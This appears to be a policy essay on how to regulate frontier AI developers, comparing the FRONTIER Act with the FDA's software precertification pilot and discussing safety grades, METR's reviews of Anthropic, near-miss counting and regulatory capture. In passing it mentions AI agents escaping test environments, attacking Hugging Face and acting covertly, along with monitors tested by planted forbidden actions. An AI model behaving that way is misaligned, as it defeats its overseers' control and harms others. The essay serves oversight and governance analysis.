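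A regulator also needs the power to order corrections. This power matters more for AI than for medical software because the FDA can always refuse a company's next product, while an AI regulator without a veto over releases would have no similar leverage over a developer until a danger became imminent. The July bill does not clearly allow corrective orders, though Trahan's November revision is supposed to add them.

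Under the July bill, only evaluators have a status that the Under Secretary can withdraw. Congress could let the Under Secretary suspend a large developer's disclosure statement for listed failures, such as refusing access to an evaluator. That power would turn registration into a licence, and it would be easier to use if it included partial limits like the one on Wells Fargo.

### Updating definitions after *Chevron*

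An agency will now find it harder to claim the last power, to update definitions, if the statute only implies it. For 40 years, under a doctrine named after the *Chevron* case, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means and follow the agency's interpretation only as far as it persuades them.

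*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates the change with electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but did not expressly tell it to refine the definition. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Today the court would probably choose whichever reading it found more faithful to the statute.

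A developer could bring the same kind of case over the definition of "frontier model". Suppose a federal law covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, as an early draft of California's SB 1047 did. If an agency announced that models trained with 2×10^25 operations now met that standard, a developer could argue that Congress had never authorized the agency to set a new threshold. The agency might win in court, but it might also regulate more timidly to avoid being sued.

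Congress can prevent most such disputes by expressly telling an agency to define a term and update the definition, but it must still decide how much freedom to give the agency. Permission to change a compute threshold may not allow the agency to switch to a capability test when training methods change. Very broad permission may run into the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear authorization from Congress before an agency uses a power of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for coverage, in which the agency adds a capability test ten years later because a new type of AI needs little compute. A skeptical court could decide that Congress had not clearly approved such a large extension of licensing.

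The related nondelegation doctrine limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give an agency. It is currently easy to satisfy. A statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some commentators expect the Court to make the test stricter, so a careful law would name the kinds of criteria the agency may use, such as compute, spending and measured capabilities, and state the definition's purpose.

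By this standard, the FRONTIER Act is uneven. It expressly requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification", which should hold up well after *Loper Bright*. It also requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms when setting thresholds, although the figures can only go up. The House text refers to thresholds in lettered subsections, but the definitions in that section are numbered. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but a developer's lawyers could dispute it. They could also cite the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow".

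Even when an agency has clear authority, using it can be slow. The agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, answer them and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This takes from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules can add several more months. Rules can become outdated in the meantime. In the 1990s, American export controls on supercomputers relied on a measure of processing speed, but ordinary computers kept exceeding its limits, and eventually the measure itself became useless. Congress can shorten the process, for example by letting an agency change a threshold at once and take comments afterward.

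### An office created by a definition

The FRONTIER Act gives nearly all of the work to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but it creates the position only in its definitions, in a clause saying that the Secretary of Commerce shall appoint the person. The bill doesn't establish an office or authorize any money or special hiring, and the fees it collects from developers may cover only the cost of registration. The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded it, would have authorized $100 million a year for three years for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal salaries.

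The other under secretaries in the department need Senate confirmation. The Constitution lets Congress authorize a department head to appoint lower-ranking officers, so the arrangement is probably lawful. But the Constitution also requires that such offices be "established by Law", and a developer challenging one of the Under Secretary's rules could argue that a definition does not establish an office. Congress could remove this argument by adding a short section that establishes the office. The version of H.R. 9363, a June 2026 bill, published by the House Science Committee (2026) includes such a section for a Center for AI Security and Innovation, with a 60-day deadline.

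The lack of resources is a more serious problem than the wording. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to finish three sets of rules, covering safety frameworks, evaluators and modifications. Established agencies often take longer than that to write a single rule, and this one would have to hire staff first. It would then have to license evaluators and review every incident report developers submit. Congress could still fund the work through spending bills, but it would have to do so every year.

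Missing the deadlines would weaken the bill's main check on the largest developers. They wouldn't have to hire an independent evaluator until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to do the work. If the Under Secretary took three years to license the first evaluator, a developer could legally go four years without an assessment. Developers would still have to publish safety frameworks a year after enactment, even if nobody had yet written the minimum requirements.

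## Measuring whether an organization is safe

Even an evaluator with ample staff and every legal power would need a way to tell a safe developer from an unsafe one. In its pilot, the FDA spent several years trying to measure the quality of nine software companies and published what it learned.

### The premises behind the excellence appraisal

The FDA gave three premises for appraising companies:

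- A company that consistently and rigorously uses appropriate processes to develop, monitor and maintain its software will produce safe and effective software.
- Some of the information in an application to sell a device describes how the company works in general, so it applies to the company's other devices too.
- Making sure that a company keeps using and improving good processes can be more effective and efficient than reviewing the same information again for every device.

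The premise about good processes is hard to apply to frontier AI because it requires knowing which processes are "appropriate". Software engineers broadly agree on how to prevent ordinary bugs, but nobody knows a training process that reliably gives a frontier model the aims its developer intended. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. But it judges that the company's training processes were only "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. The stronger conclusion also rests on experience with earlier models and on examining the new ones.

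The premise is more plausible for security. If a company limits who can copy model weights and checks that the limits work, theft becomes less likely whichever model is on the servers.

Some evidence applies to all of a developer's models, such as how it vets employees and responds to incidents, but this evidence goes out of date as models improve. A medical software company's system for tracking bugs should work about as well for its next app as for its last one, but an AI developer's monitoring system that catches nearly every forbidden action by this year's model may miss many by next year's, even if the company is just as careful.

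The pilot never tested whether continuous oversight works better than repeated reviews, because every product still went through ordinary review. Continuous oversight makes sense for frontier AI, where much of the risk arises between releases or in models that a developer never releases, but it would take a lot of work. METR recently spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying a single question, and an evaluator under the FRONTIER Act would have to cover far more every six months.

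### What the appraisals produced

FDA staff at first visited each company for three or four days, and later did much of the work remotely. They talked to engineers and security staff, and also to people in customer service and human resources. From the visits, public comments and published research, the agency collected 250 performance indicators and metrics, which it sorted into nine categories:

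- complaints
- data quality
- defects
- device activations and whether users keep using the product
- regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work
- releases
- rollbacks, in which a company returns to an earlier version after a bad release
- services
- security

The FDA found that figures like these, tracked over time, were more informative than a company's written procedures alone. It also noticed that some companies could show that they followed their procedures, while the most mature could point to specific occasions when a measurement had led them to change a process or a device. An evaluator could ask an AI developer for similar examples, such as the last test result that delayed a launch.

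The early appraisals had no preset criteria because the agency did not want to settle on a design too soon. As a result, their findings were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The agency concluded that a permanent program would have to use specially trained teams and define in advance what an appraisal covers.

The FDA's own reviewers were also inconsistent. The agency's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) describes a test in which staff reviewed applications with some of the software documents hidden. Reviewers differed in which of the missing documents they needed to reach a result comparable to an ordinary review. The agency also found many measures of how well products ran, but few of whether they made patients healthier. An AI evaluator would have a similar problem, since counting failed safety checks is much easier than measuring whether a catastrophe has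 become less likely.

The short summaries that left reviewers with more questions than answers were especially unhelpful to those who had not seen an appraisal themselves. Officials who receive an evaluator's report on an AI developer will usually not have seen the appraisal either, so they will need either the full record or a clear verdict from someone they trust.

### Testing the company and testing the model

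The pilot's most important finding for AI is that appraisals could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. The FDA considered those reviews particularly valuable for riskier and novel devices, and it had not worked out which low-risk devices could safely skip review based on an appraisal alone. Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, defended the whole-firm approach after the pilot ended. But even under the approach he describes in *Digital Health Precertification*, riskier devices would have gone through ordinary review however good their makers were.

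A new frontier model is both novel and risky. What it can do and how it behaves, including whether it will help someone build a weapon, are the closest equivalent to a medical device's clinical performance. How well it resists jailbreaks and hidden instructions is closest to the device's cybersecurity. An evaluator can't learn either by studying how the company is organized.

Anthropic's argument about misalignment depends heavily on evidence of this kind. Its report's table of contents lists eight claims. The first four are about the models, for example that they are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Most of the others are about the company, including whether its safeguards would prevent harm from a misaligned model. A regulator that examined only the company would have to trust Anthropic on about half of the argument.

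Company review can still reduce the work of reviewing each model. The FDA thought a thorough appraisal of a company could let reviewers skip the general material and concentrate on what was specific to each device. Similarly, an evaluator could check once a year whether a developer's testing team has enough time, computing power and authority. If it does, the evaluator could accept most of the team's results and repeat only a sample of the tests. A small update might need a few tests, while a much more capable model would need the full set.

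Model tests are sometimes weaker evidence than information about the whole company. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have "saturated", meaning that models score too well for the tests to distinguish a good model from a better one. To find out how much AI is speeding up research, an evaluator then has to look at the company as a whole.

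### Grades for AI developers

The best-known grades for AI developers come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the experts' grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

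The table compares the July 2026 results with the overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, July 2025 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Governance and accountability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 2.64 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2.10 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 1.76 | C | C- |
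| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 1.06 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | 0.62 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 1.23 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 0.37 | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

The top four companies all scored higher than a year earlier, although the reviewers criticized all four for weakening or dropping pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The increases may come from fuller published frameworks or from changes in the indicators. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed or tell whether Anthropic's gain of 0.02 is meaningful.

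The index also measures openness as much as safety. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and most of the evidence for the others is public, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The institute says the grades of the Chinese companies without a published framework largely reflect Chinese regulation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

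OpenAI led the risk assessment category in July 2026, the month its agents attacked Hugging Face. One incident can't discredit a grade, and the reviewers had stopped collecting evidence on June 3. They had also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before, not after, broad internal use, and to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. This advice was more useful than the grade because it identified specific weaknesses that OpenAI could fix and an evaluator could check.

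Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, took a more detailed approach in 2025, scoring twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted all the best practices found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Detailed criteria should make such scores easier to reproduce than the FDA's early appraisals. But the researchers graded only the written frameworks, which companies may not follow well in practice.

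### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had access to more of a developer's internal information than the people who compile public indexes. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed little risk of sabotage, using drafts that included the material Anthropic later redacted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review of that section of the August 2026 report, and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

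METR next studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This rough estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace under different assumptions about the benchmarks, and Lorica reports that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

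This mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project.

In August, Anthropic's public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

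In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

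The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, so no one could tell from the data which side of the threshold the company was on. A legislature that used such a threshold would have to specify what happens when the result is this uncertain. It could require the stricter safeguards unless the developer can show that it is below the threshold, which would remove most of the advantage of choosing "less than two" over "roughly two".

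The public can't check METR's conclusions very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up its competitors. In METR's view, readers therefore have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The published assessment has some of the same weakness as the FDA's short summaries, although METR at least describes what is missing. Mowshowitz (2026) suggested in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should demand the full version.

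METR's work shows that a skilled outside team can learn things about a developer that could not be learned from any public index. The team had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. But the work covered one question at one company that chose to cooperate, and it did not produce a score comparable with OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's.

### Safety-culture surveys and accidents

None of these assessments directly measures safety culture. Older industries usually measure it with anonymous surveys, which the EU's code of practice also suggests for AI developers. A typical question is whether managers act on safety concerns.

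The scores predict accidents, though not very well. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues combined the results of many earlier studies. Workplaces with better scores tended to have fewer injuries afterward, but the correlation was only between 0.2 and 0.3, meaning the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in injuries. Past injuries predicted survey scores slightly better than the scores predicted later injuries, so a bad score partly reflects accidents that have already happened.

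Nuclear power is a closer comparison because its worst accidents are rare and do great damage. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared survey results from nearly all American nuclear plants with the plants' safety records. Plants with better scores tended to have better records at about the same time, but the evidence that scores predicted later performance was more tentative. The records covered fairly common problems, such as unplanned shutdowns. No study of American plants could show that surveys predict meltdowns, because those plants have had only one major accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979.

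Common injuries and rare disasters can also have different causes. In early 2005, BP's oil refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries, which managers took as a sign that the site was safe. In March an explosion there killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board later found that the injury rate was misleading because it was a poor measure of the condition of the equipment that contained flammable liquids. A survey of more than a thousand workers, delivered two months before the explosion, had found an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident, but the company did not act on it in time.

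This is an argument for asking an AI developer's employees about specific dangers and requiring someone with authority to respond. Comparing average scores between companies would be less useful, because employees at one lab may be more critical than those at another, and many employees own shares that could lose value after a bad result.

AI companies already use staff surveys as evidence about risk, but the answers are hard to interpret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which reviews a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report, cites METR's earlier research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated responses to such questions. In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa. METR estimated that the company's models were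 improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right because they measure different things, but a regulator who had only the polls might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Too few disasters to compare

There are so few frontier developers that it would take far too long to check a rating by seeing whether highly rated companies have fewer disasters.

Suppose five companies build frontier AI for ten years, which gives 50 firm-years of experience. If each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, the expected number of disasters is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected number is 1. The second industry is twice as dangerous as the first, but their records would probably look much alike. If every firm-year is independent, the probability of no disaster at all is

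0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 at a yearly risk of 1%, and 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 at a yearly risk of 2%.

| Disasters in ten years | Probability if the yearly risk is 1% | Probability if the yearly risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 36% |
| One | 31% | 37% |
| Two or more | 9% | 26% |

Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should be only 62% confident that the true risk was 1% after seeing ten years without a disaster. Even with a yearly risk of 5%, the chance of a clean record would be 8%.

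Telling an annual rate of 1% from one of 2% would take about 900 firm-years of data, or 180 years with five companies, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Checking whether highly rated companies are safer than poorly rated ones would take even longer, because the same few companies would have to be split into two groups.

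The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. But the models of 2036 will be very different from those of 2026, so a good record from the earlier years might not be informative about the later ones. A developer therefore can't prove that it is safe by pointing out that it has never caused a disaster. Nor would a single disaster prove that a company was worse run than its competitors.

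### Near misses

Near misses are events that could have led to a disaster but did not. They are more common than disasters, so an evaluator has more events to count. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every disaster. The five companies would then have about 5 near misses a year in total if each company's yearly risk of disaster was 1%, and about 10 if it was 2%. An evaluator could tell the two apart in roughly two years instead of 180.

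Counting near misses helps estimate the risk of disaster only if the two have the same causes and the ratio between them is stable. At Texas City, the injuries being counted had different causes from the disaster. For AI, an agent that gets out of its test environment is a much better warning of a serious loss of control than a chatbot that gives rude answers, so the evaluator has to choose carefully what to count.

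More seriously, companies can count only the near misses they notice. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. A competitor that reported two might have better controls or worse monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so a count of near misses made during those months would have left it out. In retrospect, the company rated the risk of misuse for known chemical and biological weapons as higher.

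How long a company takes to notice and stop a problem may be more informative than how many problems it reports. In OpenAI's September incident, the long delay was between detecting the problem and stopping the job, which showed the company what to fix.

Aviation partly addresses the reporting problem by making reports less risky for the people who file them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and pilots who report promptly can avoid some penalties for unintentional violations. The FRONTIER Act's incident rule is broader than California's and should produce more data. But the reports would go to the department that can restrict models, so developers would have some reason to interpret "loss of control" narrowly.

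### When an indicator becomes a target

Measures tend to become less reliable once something depends on them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The FDA's category of rollbacks is an example. A company with few rollbacks may be releasing good software, or it may be leaving bad versions in place. When nothing depends on the figure, it helps the company's engineers find problems. If a regulator rewarded low numbers, a manager would have a reason to leave a faulty version running in the hope of fixing it, instead of rolling it back.

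The same would happen with many measures of AI safety. Staff could classify incidents as less serious than they were, or launch a model in several small steps so that none was large enough to need a review. A developer that had to report its average time to stop a dangerous job could improve the figure by quickly stopping many harmless jobs.

Regulation could also discourage voluntary disclosure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for revealing alarming things when it did not have to. If those disclosures lowered the company's grade or helped the state sue it, next year's report might contain fewer of them. A regulator could reduce this effect by penalizing concealment much more heavily than the problems themselves.

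Changing the measures regularly makes them harder to game, but it also makes results hard to compare from one year to the next. Anthropic updated its threshold for the automation of AI research between its two risk reports of 2026. A company can have good reasons for such a change, especially when the old tests have saturated. But if the company being measured chooses when to change the threshold, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the change improves the test or helps the company evade it.

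Unannounced tests are harder for a company to game. In 2015, undercover testers reportedly got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests showed that screening was poor without anyone having to wait for an attack. An evaluator could similarly have an agent attempt a forbidden but harmless action inside a developer's systems and time how long it takes someone to notice and stop it. The evaluator could also have an employee raise a realistic safety concern and track how far up the company it gets.

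Evaluators can run such tests often enough to get useful statistics even for a single company. If a monitoring system caught 95 of 100 planted actions, an evaluator would know much more about it than after ten years without a disaster. But the developer would learn over time what the planted actions look like, so the evaluator would have to keep inventing new ones. The result would also apply only to the models and kinds of action tested, so the evaluator would need to repeat the test when a more capable model arrived.

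## Capture by industry and misuse by government

An evaluator with good tests can still go easy on a developer, and an official can use an honest report to punish a company for its politics. Both risks grow with the amount of judgment a law leaves to those who apply it, and assessing a whole company takes a lot of judgment.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or evaluator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. It rarely involves bribes. Carpenter, the historian of drug regulation, and David Moss set a demanding test for it in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should be able to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and worked for that shift. Companies' support for a rule isn't enough to show capture, because good rules sometimes suit companies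 too.

### How companies gain influence over regulators

Regulators often have to rely on companies for information. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, its own employees did much of the certification work on the government's behalf. The officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know how powerful Boeing had made a new flight-control system. That system later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The 737 MAX was regulated as a product, so product-based regulation does not prevent this problem. An AI regulator would depend on companies even more, because developers have the models, the internal data and most of the people who understand them.

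Staff also move between regulators and companies. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. But an agency that refused to hire anyone from the industry would struggle to find qualified people, and AI companies pay far more than the government does.

Payment is a more direct influence. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Refusing to approve Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk.

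Companies can also benefit from rules that keep out rivals. The economist George Stigler noted in 1971 that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline into the market since its creation in 1938. The board licensed companies, so developer licences could carry the same risk. Compulsory assessments can also keep out rivals, even if no official refuses anyone. A start-up that grew past the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold would have 90 days to hire a licensed evaluator, and its established competitors might already have booked all of them.

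### Why judging a whole company cuts both ways

A bank examiner may work with the same managers for years and come to trust them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Evaluators of AI developers would also have long relationships with the companies they assess. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator could lose a large part of its business by offending one.

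Vague standards make it easier for inspectors to be lenient. If a law requires a healthy risk culture, an inspector can approve almost any company without writing anything false. Leniency is harder when the law sets a specific limit, such as five minutes to stop a dangerous training job, because the inspector would have to ignore a clear violation to pass a developer that took an hour.

On the other hand, product rules contain many technical details that few outsiders follow, such as which changes to a model count as substantial. A company can win a valuable exception to these rules without attracting much attention. Journalists and legislators can more easily understand a company's duty to have a chief risk officer who doesn't also run research. They are also more likely to notice a decision about a whole company than one of many decisions about updates to its models. Company-wide regulation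 therefore seems most vulnerable to capture when its standards are general, as they were in the FDA's precertification pilot.

### Who defined excellence in the FDA pilot

*Apple, Verily and J&J Among 9 Selected for FDA Digital Health Pilot* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the FDA chose nine participants from 103 applicants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The agency wanted a mix of small and large companies and of low-risk and high-risk products. But the FDA announcement also lists a "demonstrated record of quality and organizational excellence" among the selection factors, so the agency was working out how to define excellence by studying companies that already looked excellent. That is a reasonable way to collect good practices, but it can't show whether an appraisal would catch a bad company.

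The participants also helped shape the criteria before the FDA had worked out how to enforce them. They gave the agency the measures they already used to develop and test software, and its digital health chief, Bakul Patel, said he expected varied input on how the industry defines excellence. At a workshop in January 2018, Patel said the agency wanted the program "to align as closely as possible to how businesses run and make products" (Mezher, 2018, *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health Pre-Cert Program*). When a representative of Johnson & Johnson asked how the FDA would enforce its rules against precertified companies, Patel replied that the agency did not yet have a precise idea.

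RAPS (2018) reported that Patel later said he regretted calling the program a pilot, because it was really a development program that the FDA was creating with digital health experts and others. The agency invited everyone else to comment, but Bloomberg Law's *FitBit, Verily Make Inroads at FDA as it Weighs Software Rules* (2019) suggested that taking part could give the volunteers an advantage as the FDA developed its new methods, even if their products did not reach the market any faster.

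Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, first wrote to the FDA about the pilot in October 2018, and the agency answered in June 2019. On October 30, 2019, the senators published that answer and a second letter asking for more information by November 20, according to *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA’s Oversight* (2019), from Warren's office. They doubted that the approach would keep patients safe and that the FDA had the authority to try it.

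The FDA sent the senators a 19-page answer, and they replied with a second letter containing 10 pages of further questions and requests (Stawicki, 2019, *FDA’s Special Treatment Of Big Tech Faces Mounting Scrutiny*). The senators complained that the FDA was still "exploring what types of data are appropriate to demonstrate excellence" and had given no more detail about the evidence it used to judge companies. Without that detail, outsiders could not tell whether the FDA was applying a demanding standard or accepting whatever a famous company showed it.

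Stawicki also quotes Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, who argued that subjective standards for medical devices end up very low and that prestigious companies have often hidden the risks of their products. A vice president at the biotech company Amgen, which was not in the pilot, told the FDA in 2018 that it was unclear how an organization could show under the proposed criteria that it consistently produced good clinical evidence. A vague test may be harder to pass for companies that had no part in developing it, which would protect the companies that helped write it from competition.

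Patel left the FDA for Google in 2022, a few months before the agency published its final report. Google already owned Fitbit, and Verily belonged to the same parent company. Moves from regulator to industry are common and legal, and there is no sign that this one affected the pilot.

This shows a risk of capture, but it would not pass Carpenter and Moss's test. The Paperwork Reduction Act explains why the group was so small, and no company got an easier decision, because every product still went through ordinary review. A captured agency would also probably have declared the program a success, and the FDA did not. The pilot ended before a precertified company with a profitable product began to perform badly, which would have been the harder test.

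### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a very large developer would hire its own evaluator from those the government has licensed. The House text requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest. Evaluators would have to report where their money comes from and audit their staff and leadership for ties to the AI industry. The person who signs each assessment would have to certify that the evaluator has no conflicts, and the same rules would apply to subcontractors.

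Evaluators judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The bill requires them to be independent of the AI industry, but most of their income may come from two or three AI companies. The Under Secretary will have to decide what independence means in that situation. The bill is stricter about the yearly compliance audit, even though the audit matters less. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. It has no such express rules for evaluators, although the Under Secretary could add them.

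After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling most consulting services to their audit clients, and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate after five years. The July bill applies neither rule to AI evaluators. A rotation rule would be especially useful for assessments that continue for years, though it would be hard to apply if very few people were qualified to lead them.

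The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on how many evaluators there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out of the market, and how independent they are from the industry. This is a good idea because the department that licenses evaluators would otherwise be the main judge of whether its licensing works, though the office can only recommend changes.

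Trahan's November revision would have the government assign evaluators to developers. The best evidence for assignment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some of the plants, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment also changed how auditors were paid and checked, the improvement can't all be credited to assignment. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than judgments about a company's governance.

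Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would let evaluators certify themselves instead of requiring a licence. Hashim does not report any rule about who pays, so developers would presumably choose and pay their own evaluators.

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Trahan's revision | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer, from a licensed list | The government | Presumably the developer |
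| How an evaluator qualifies | The government licenses it | Not clear from published reports | It certifies itself and registers |
| Who sets standards for evaluators | The Under Secretary | Not clear from published reports | Nobody in the executive branch |

### The race to the cheapest audit

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as Hashim reports. The developer pays for the audit, but the public gets most of the benefit of a careful one. Suppose a thorough assessment costs $20 million and takes hundreds of hours of engineers' time, while a superficial one costs $2 million. If both satisfy the law, a developer has to care a great deal about safety or its reputation to buy the thorough one. Evaluators that insist on thorough assessments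 will therefore lose clients to less demanding competitors.

The usual reply is that competition can improve evaluators if a regulator removes the bad ones. Evaluators would still compete on price, but they would do it by finding cheaper ways to meet the standard. A licence also gives an evaluator something to lose. A simple model shows when that is enough. Suppose an evaluator has n clients that each pay the same fee. If it is strict with one client, there is a probability q that the client will leave. If it is lenient, there is a probability p that the regulator will notice and revoke its licence, which would cost it all n clients. Strictness is the better business decision when

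p × n > q

With ten clients and a 60% chance that a criticized client leaves, the regulator needs to catch only a little over 6% of lenient assessments, but with two clients it needs to catch more than 30%. Frontier AI looks more like the two-client case because it has so few very large developers.

The model leaves out honesty and professional pride, which also matter, but it helps to compare the proposals. Government assignment reduces q, since a developer can't replace an evaluator it dislikes. Anthropic's draft has no licence to revoke, so p is close to zero unless lawsuits or bad publicity serve the same purpose. The July version of the FRONTIER Act could have a high p, but only if the Under Secretary looks for lenient evaluators instead of waiting for a catastrophe to expose them. The bill lets the Under Secretary do this by ordering a further assessment to reproduce an earlier one's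 findings. Repeating a random sample of assessments with a different evaluator would probably reduce capture more than adding conflict-of-interest rules.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Many of the remedies for capture give officials more power over companies, and officials can use that power to punish a company they dislike. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over the use of Anthropic's Claude models, and disagreed about mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree to terms. When it did not, he wrote on social media that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). In another post, President Trump told every federal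 agency to stop using the company's technology. Neither post cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026).

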